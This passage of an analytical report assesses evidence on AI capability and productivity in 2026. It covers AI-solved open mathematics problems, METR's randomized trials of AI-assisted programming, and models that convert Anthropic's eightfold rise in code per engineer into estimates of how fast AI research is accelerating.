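Another result, routine only by comparison with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, concerns how many fewer times a quantum algorithm needs to look up parts of its input than an ordinary one. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs q look-ups to compute some function. An ordinary algorithm that can make random choices may need as many as q^k, and researchers wanted to know the largest possible k. In 1998 they knew only that it was between 2 and 6. Before the release they had narrowed it to between 3 and 4, and the model showed that it is essentially 4. If q is 100, raising k from 3 to 4 increases the number of look-ups from a million to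 100 million. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a favourite problem of his since 1998 and welcomes the answer.

### Whether hundreds of theorems amount to progress

Aaronson described October 6 as one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics, but said that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the conjecture. She started reading the proof that night and found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Important claims were scattered across the paper, and she had to ask Astra to put them together.

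David Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, had argued in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems is often not the hard part of mathematics. For example, one theorem in an old preprint was easy to prove once Bessis had found the right definitions, which other mathematicians later used in a 700-page book. The profession nevertheless gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems. If Bessis is right, hundreds of correct proofs could add less to mathematics than their number suggests, because people had already found the concepts and posed the questions. Nicholas Williams similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians must also work out which conjectures are good.

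However, some of the proofs seem to contain new concepts. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using. Roman Sauer called the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems "deeply creative". He recognised in both one of his own favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. Scientific American had attributed the August results to a superhuman patience for fitting existing pieces together. That description partly fits Sauer's example, since the trick came from people. But using it here required recognising that it would work on those two problems, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight.

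Most of these judgements come from the first three days after the release. The mathematicians had known the problems for years, so their opinions about which ones were important deserve a lot of weight. Their opinions about the proofs deserve less weight because the mathematicians had barely had time to read them.

A better measure of progress is whether other people build on a result. People quickly built on the unit distance disproof of May. By August, OpenAI could list five follow-up papers, one of which showed that the sum-product conjecture, also well known, is false for real numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, the quasi-Riemann paper had also inspired follow-up work by October 10.

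AI can also build new methods. One of the October papers gave a way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps, using a completely different approach from earlier methods. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI released a proof in November that no method can have a smaller exponent. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent could go down to 2. Learning that this common belief was wrong is progress, even if nobody yet understands the proof well.

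### Reliability and breadth within mathematics

Someone who gave this model a single open problem from a similar list should expect it to fail about nine times in ten. That success rate is low, but no human mathematician could solve 234 open problems in so many fields. For users, how often the model presents a wrong answer as a solution matters as much as how often it fails. If it produced 400 apparent solutions, of which 372 were good, 93% of them would be correct. If it produced 1,000 with the same 372 good ones, only 37% would be correct, although the success rate would be 9.3% in both cases. Wrong solutions were a serious problem for Aletheia, which got most of its answers to Erdős problems wrong.

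The release is much stronger evidence of breadth. The results come from most of the main areas of mathematics, so a lucky match between the model and one kind of problem can't explain them. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples, which largely removes the suspicion, reasonable after the unit distance disproof, that AI succeeds mainly by searching for exceptions to what people believe. But somebody had already stated each problem precisely, so the results are little evidence of whether the model can find good problems by itself.

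OpenAI could also give all 4,000 problems to an older model, which would provide the control comparison that its unit distance announcement lacked. Testing a newer model on the problems that remain unsolved would show whether progress continues once the easier ones are gone.

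## Trials of whether AI makes programmers faster

Programmers who report that AI has doubled their speed are comparing their work with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran an experiment that measured how long such work takes with and without AI. AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed it had sped them up. The models used are now long out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers today, but it is still the clearest evidence of how badly people can misjudge the effect.

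### The early 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

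Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and reported the time they spent, including on changes that reviewers asked for.

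Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they believed AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, when it had increased it to about 71. Outside experts overestimated the savings even more. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

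### Why a coin flip supports a claim about cause

If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for easy tasks, which would have made it look like a time-saver, or used it only when they were stuck, which would have made it look like a waste of time. Assigning tasks by coin flip should make the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Any difference in time then comes either from permission to use AI or from chance, and the confidence interval indicates how much chance could contribute.

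With only 246 tasks, the AI group still ended up by chance with slightly harder ones, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Raw times were 34% longer with AI, and adjusting for those forecasts reduced the gap to 19%.

The developers also had to describe each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies often counted lines of code or completed tasks, but AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split a job into smaller tasks. In another earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, AI made programmers 56% faster, but they were all building the same basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

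Comparisons without a control group can mislead even when the data are plentiful. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they started working with AI agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so the before-and-after change doesn't show that the agents were responsible.

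### Why the developers were slower, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them:

- The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things.
- Its output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to its code.
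- The developers expected too much of AI, which presumably led them to use it where it didn't help.

The evidence counted against six other explanations, including weak models (most of the developers used some of the best then available) and cheating by people who used AI on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. One of these was that the developers didn't get the best out of the models. They had the models generate fairly little text, and a more elaborate set-up might have made the output more reliable. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to test any single explanation properly. They also think that AI might well speed people up in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon do so even in the projects studied.

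Screen recordings give some idea of why the developers misjudged the effect. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But developers don't normally do the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't use ordinary work to check their beliefs about how much AI helped. A user who sincerely reports a speed-up can therefore be wrong about its size, or may even have been slowed down.

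### The follow-up trial and its minus sign

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned there that the results were unreliable. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed, where 1 means AI made no difference.

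| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the same 16, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers needed 18% less time with AI. People have misread this as a slowdown because METR (2026) calls it "a speedup of -18%", but the formula in the first paper gives a negative number when AI saves time, and METR introduces the new figures as "some evidence for speedup". The original group's estimate moved by 37 percentage points, from a slowdown to a speed-up, so *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, is wrong to describe it as "essentially unchanged".

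Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result proves that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed since the first trial is stronger. If the two estimates for the original group are independent, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about one time in 40. Some of the gap could come from the six developers who didn't return, but better tools are the more likely cause.

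The first trial was unusually careful, and it found that AI slowed programmers down by 19%. METR collected the data between February and June 2025 and published the result in July. By the end of that year, the best available estimate for programmers from the same group was a speedup. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that programmers have since abandoned, so it is not good evidence about current AI.

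### Why the second trial probably understated the gain

By late 2025 many developers relied on coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for a long time without help. They were reluctant to give them up, even for a study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

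To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 80%.

1. Without AI, the ten tasks take 20 hours.
2. With AI, six tasks take 1.8 hours each and four take 0.4 hours each, which makes 12.4 hours. The true saving is 38%.
3. The developer keeps the four tasks out of the trial, because the coin might forbid AI on them.
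4. The coin divides the remaining six tasks fairly, and the trial finds a saving of 10%.

In this example, the coin flip gave the right answer for the six tasks in the trial, but those six don't represent the developer's work. The same bias arises when the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part. Another bias came from developers who were less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if they had to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers mainly gave up on the long tasks, the average time without AI was too short, which again made AI look less useful than it was.

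Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose an agent works on one task for an hour while the developer works on another. If the developer counts the hour towards both tasks, AI looks slower than it is, but if they count it only towards their own, the agent's task seems to have taken almost no time. This problem could bias the result in either direction, whereas METR expects the missing tasks and people to have lowered the measured gain.

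That expectation depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial gave reason to doubt their judgement. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tested that judgement using the published data. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So the developers were right about where AI helped more, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. The estimated saving for the developer who gained most was 25%.

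TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data. It assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the sample, which raised the average saving to 20%. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess, and the figure could easily be too low. When AI shortens a task from 20 hours to two, the saving is 90%, and if developers withheld all such tasks, the sample contains nothing like them.

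### Estimates from 2026

After these difficulties, METR tried other methods. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. But when respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

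These answers can both be right, because people take on different tasks once AI makes some of them cheap. Suppose a programmer used to spend six hours a day on difficult bugs, where AI is no help, and two hours on small tools, which AI now makes ten times faster. With AI, the old day's work would take 6.2 hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.3 times. But the programmer now spends five hours on bugs and three on tools. Without AI, those three hours of tools would have taken 30, so the new day's work would have taken 35 hours instead of eight, a gain of 4.4 times. Most of the extra tools weren't worth making before, so the value of the work has risen by less than that. METR (2026) gives the general rule:

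gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Someone who asks a programmer "how much faster are you?" may get any of these three numbers.

There are good reasons to suspect that the survey's figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown among experienced developers.

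Records of actual work can avoid some of these problems. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code. For seven staff members in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR calls this a soft upper bound and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower, because people give agents the tasks that suit them.

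METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the newest trial, a pilot. All participants had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

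This design avoids the problems of 2025, because nobody chooses the task or has to work without AI. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, since anyone can immediately check whether a change helped by timing the script. So it would be a mistake to multiply the 1.8 by an estimate of the gain from Opus 4.6 and apply the result to programming in general.

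The best estimate for early 2026 is probably that AI made experienced programmers between 1.2 and 2 times as productive. The lower figure is how fast the returning developers worked with AI, relative to working without it, in a trial that probably understated the gain. The upper figure is the highest median for the value of work in a survey that probably overstated the gain. The gain is almost certainly larger in December 2026 because the models are much better, but we can't tell from the pilot how much larger. Programmers at AI companies may gain more than others, though much of the evidence about them comes from staff surveys, such as Anthropic's, which can have the same weaknesses.

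### Why a faster programmer isn't a sign of general intelligence

Programmers used to write machine instructions by hand. They became much more productive once compilers could translate programs from a language people can read into those instructions. Spreadsheets did something similar for people who used to recalculate every column of a budget when one figure changed. Nobody thinks either invention was close to AGI, because each does one kind of work.

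A little arithmetic shows how much a narrow tool can achieve. Suppose a tool makes a share s of a job k times faster and doesn't affect the rest. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If an AI system instantly does half of a programmer's job, the programmer can become twice as productive, even if the system can't do any of the other half. A doubling is therefore quite likely whether AGI is near or far off, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is not much above 1.

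The same formula shows that to make a whole job G times faster, a tool must help with at least 1 − 1/G of it, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. Doubling the speed requires help with at least half of the job, and a tenfold gain requires help with at least 90%. A very large gain in finished work is therefore evidence that the tool helps with a wide range of tasks, but only within that job. A tenfold gain on the tasks that people choose to give an AI system isn't evidence of such range, because those tasks may all be of one kind.

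Firms' records suggest that the gains from AI were still concentrated in writing code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, but finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and led to revisions more often, so the extra code piled up at review, which depended on people.

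Other research found larger gains that also shrank between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. Neither study assigned AI at random, so other differences between users and non-users could explain part of the gains. Still, we would expect gains to shrink from one stage to the next if a tool is much better at writing code than at the rest of the job.

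A general model doesn't necessarily make people more productive either. The models in METR's first trial could generate text on almost any subject, but they slowed down programmers who knew their own projects well.

Finished software increasing as fast as code, without firms hiring more reviewers, would be a better sign of generality, because AI would then have to be doing the reviewing and a good part of the planning. The evidence would be stronger still if the same model produced gains of that size in many unrelated occupations, without a special tool for each and with less and less human supervision. Such gains would be close to direct evidence of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, though the breadth definition of Hendrycks and colleagues would still require separate tests.

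## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer

AI companies get new models before anyone else and have built much of their work around them, so the largest productivity gains are likely to appear there first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic estimates that its AI development has sped up by a factor of less than two, and outside calculations based on the code count mostly give similar results.

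### What Anthropic counted

Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code rather than just suggest it, and rose faster once models could work on their own for longer. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding.

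The average could also have risen because the mix of people contributing code changed. It covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it would rise if, for example, occasional contributors stopped coding. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a change in who writes code probably doesn't explain most of the rise. But the tools weren't assigned at random, and people may adopt a new tool just when they have a lot to build, which would also raise their output.

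Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have with no AI. The question asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, and was meant to exclude tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition and METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

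METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, in its review of a February 2026 risk report. It judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What "90% of code" meant

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction had failed, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It believed that AI wrote about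 90% of the merged code on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

The figures for 2026 have the same ambiguity. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May, while its leaders put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the higher number in its headline. The lower number is conservative, because Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work and ordinary programs generated some of the remaining lines. So by May 2026, eight months after the deadline Amodei had set, his prediction was close to true of merged code and probably true of all code at Anthropic.

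However, Claude's share of the code doesn't determine how much faster anyone works. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 while Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90%, but the total hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude writes 900, the share is again 90%, but the total is ten times as large. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of code that is worth very little with little effort. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a newer figure, but the share of work that Claude leads can't be converted into a speed either.

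### From code to researcher uplift

Total code output is more informative than Claude's share of it, but getting from there to the pace of research takes several steps. It helps to keep three multipliers apart:

- *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of programming.
- *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's whole output. An uplift of 3 is worth as much as having every researcher code, think, write and hold meetings three times as fast.
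- *Research speed-up* is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a laboratory's progress, which also depends on computing power.

Anthropic's figure of 8 is none of these. It measures how much code people produce in total, which depends on the coding uplift and also on how much of their time they spend coding. Kwa uses it to estimate researcher uplift with a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. The simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

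research output = (code)^b × (other work)^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, reading results and writing. If AI doesn't help with other work, the amount of it stays the same, and multiplying code by M multiplies research output by M^b. Kwa sets b at one half, roughly the median value that people say is reasonable. An eightfold rise in code then gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, with each doubling of code raising research output by 41%.

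As Kwa acknowledges, the uplift depends heavily on b, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. If b was 30%, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9. It would be exactly 2 if b was a third, and about 4.3 if b was 70%.

### Why the uplift stays near 2.8 in a more general model

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. It sets the elasticity of substitution, s, to 1, while the more general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula allows other values. If s is close to zero, code and other work are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. If s is large, one can largely replace the other, as when a researcher runs dozens of quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

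Let M be the amount of code and N the amount of other work, both relative to their levels before AI. Researcher uplift V is then

V = [b × M^r + (1 − b) × N^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Outsiders know M but not the coding uplift, g. The two are related as follows.

1. An hour of coding now yields g times as much code. A researcher who uses time well moves hours between coding and other work until moving one more would gain nothing. Setting the derivative of V to zero at that point gives M/N = g^s.
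2. The working day is as long as before. Producing M times as much code takes a share bM/g of it, and N times as much other work takes a share (1 − b)N. These must add up to 1.
3. Replacing M with N × g^s in that sum gives N × [b × g^(s−1) + 1 − b] = 1.
4. The same replacement in the formula for V gives V = [b × g^(s−1) + 1 − b]^(1/(s−1)). The square bracket is therefore V^(s−1), and N is V^(1−s).
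5. Since M = g^s × N, the result is **M = g^s × V^(1−s)**.

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, anyone can now solve for g and V at each value of s. If s = 2, for example, step 4 gives V = (g + 1)/2, and step 5 gives 8 = g²/V. Together they make g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.8 and V is 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are:

| Elasticity s | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift V |
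|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding uplift varies enormously with how well code substitutes for other work, but the researcher uplift hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute, researchers put the hours they save into other work and spend less time coding, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, and a modest coding uplift is enough to explain the same increase.

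These effects cancel almost exactly because of a coincidence. Near s = 1, the change in the logarithm of V is approximately

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (s − 1)

The first term in the square bracket is the benefit of substituting easier-to-produce code for other work. The second is the reduction in the coding uplift inferred from M. The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising s by one unit changes V by about 2%.

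If code output keeps growing, the estimate will depend more on the value of s. At M = 30, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5 if s = 0.5 and 8.5 if s = 2. Larger increases in code will therefore be a worse guide to research output than the eightfold rise, unless someone also measures how researchers divide their time.

The model fails completely if code and other work are perfect complements (s = 0). Every piece of research then needs fixed amounts of both, so faster coding can multiply research output by at most 1/(1 − b). With b = 1/2, even instantaneous coding could only double output, just as a tool that instantly does half of a programmer's job can only double the programmer's speed. The amount of code researchers could use would also at most double, so an eightfold rise is impossible if they write only the code they need.

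Kwa concludes that s is at least about 0.5, because a lower value would imply that AI speeds up coding more than 23 times and that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on coding. But someone who is confident that code and other work are strong complements can instead conclude that researchers are writing a great deal of code they don't need. Anthropic provides some support for this, reporting that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

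### Wordy code, low-value code and wasted time

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally useful. AI probably helps less with code that controls an expensive training run than with a throwaway script for drawing a chart. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, for example, it makes high-stakes code three times as fast to write. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

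Code written with AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). The models were much older than the ones Anthropic used in 2026. If the ratio is also 1.83 at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a rise of about 4.4 times (8/1.83) in code of the old kind. The square root of 4.4 is about 2.1. Allowing for high-stakes code as well gives a range of 1.84 to 2.08.

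Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later Claude models didn't seem much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. This is a good argument as long as people still read the code. If coding becomes so fast that nobody has time to read the code, it could become bloated without anyone noticing.

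Even concise code can be worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR often have AI make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had not thought the errors worth four years of anyone's time, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of normal work.

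The CES formula already accounts for some of this, because extra code becomes less valuable as it accumulates. But it assumes that researchers stop coding once their time would be better spent elsewhere. Kwa points out that they may keep going because writing code with AI is fun, or because their company encourages it. People who misjudge whether AI is saving them time, as the developers in METR's trial did, are also likely to misjudge when to stop using it.

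Nate Rush, who worked with Kwa at METR, wrote in a comment on a draft that these problems could be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.5 times, and its square root is 1.6. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but objected to changing one's mind so much because of a single metric. Rush also worried more than Kwa did about which employees the average covers.

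The table shows how far each assumption lowers the estimate. It uses the simple Cobb-Douglas model with half of research time spent coding. The last column uses the formula in the next part of this section, with computing power held fixed.

| Assumption | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
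| Rush's discounts for wordy and low-value code | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The estimate could also be too low, because all these figures assume that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the top figure for researcher uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's best overall guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Rush's discounts are guesses too, so the public data can't rule out either 1.6 or 2.8. Anthropic could narrow this range by sampling its old and new code, having someone remove every unnecessary line, and comparing what remains.

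### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

A researcher who has ideas three times as fast still has to test them on the same number of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in April 2026, suggests this rough formula:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. In the Cobb-Douglas model, this would take about 12 times as much code as before AI, if the extra code was as useful as the old.

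The exponents are also guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. At 0.3, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of 10. At 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 slightly more than doubles the pace. So even a perfect measurement of researcher uplift would leave the speed-up uncertain.

Better models also come from larger training runs, which don't become larger just because researchers work faster. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. On that view, a speed-up of 1.77 in research makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling overall progress takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3. People who say that AI has or hasn't "doubled progress" may therefore be using quite different thresholds.

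Kwa isn't reassured by a speed-up below 2, because computing power is also growing. It triples every year, and in Greenblatt's formula that alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, with AI assistance accounting for only a factor of two.

### Anthropic's lower estimate

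Two months before it published the eightfold figure, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Technical staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive on average, but Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times.

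Redwood Research found that last claim very hard to believe. If the speed of progress rises as a power of researcher uplift, a doubling at an uplift of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.19, far below the low end of Greenblatt's range. With that exponent, an uplift of 4 would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt suspected that employees' survey answers mostly reflected a general impression of usefulness. Some employees may also have reported the speed-up on their current tasks, which is usually larger than the rise in the value of their work.

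Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for researcher uplift in April was about 1.55, which his formula converts to a research speed-up of about 1.3. This is similar to Anthropic's estimate of the current pace, although Anthropic used a higher uplift and a weaker effect of labour on progress. If uplift later grew tenfold, progress would be twice as fast as without AI by Anthropic's figures, but research would be about 4.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's.

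The size of the uplift also affects forecasts of more capable AI. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the true uplift was fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would tentatively fall from four years to about 1.3, mostly because he would have learned that models were already more capable than he had thought. A verified fourfold uplift would be much stronger evidence than a count of lines of code, because it would mean that AI helps with most of a researcher's job.

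Anthropic had another reason for caution in April. In the first weeks that its staff used Mythos Preview, several claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

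In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and attributed it mainly to engineering rather than research judgment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast.

In September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling, but it was less confident than in earlier reports because it saw early signs of potential acceleration and its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models. According to the same document, METR suspected that the April reports of a fourfold uplift were too high. Anthropic also warned that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. It keeps many of those indicators secret,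 so outsiders must judge the pace mainly by how quickly its models improve.

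## An outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, look for signs of acceleration in data the company doesn't publish. METR reported its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, meaning ones that a program or another model can grade. METR tried to measure how quickly the models get better, whereas Anthropic's count of code per engineer measures the work that goes into research.

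### What METR could examine

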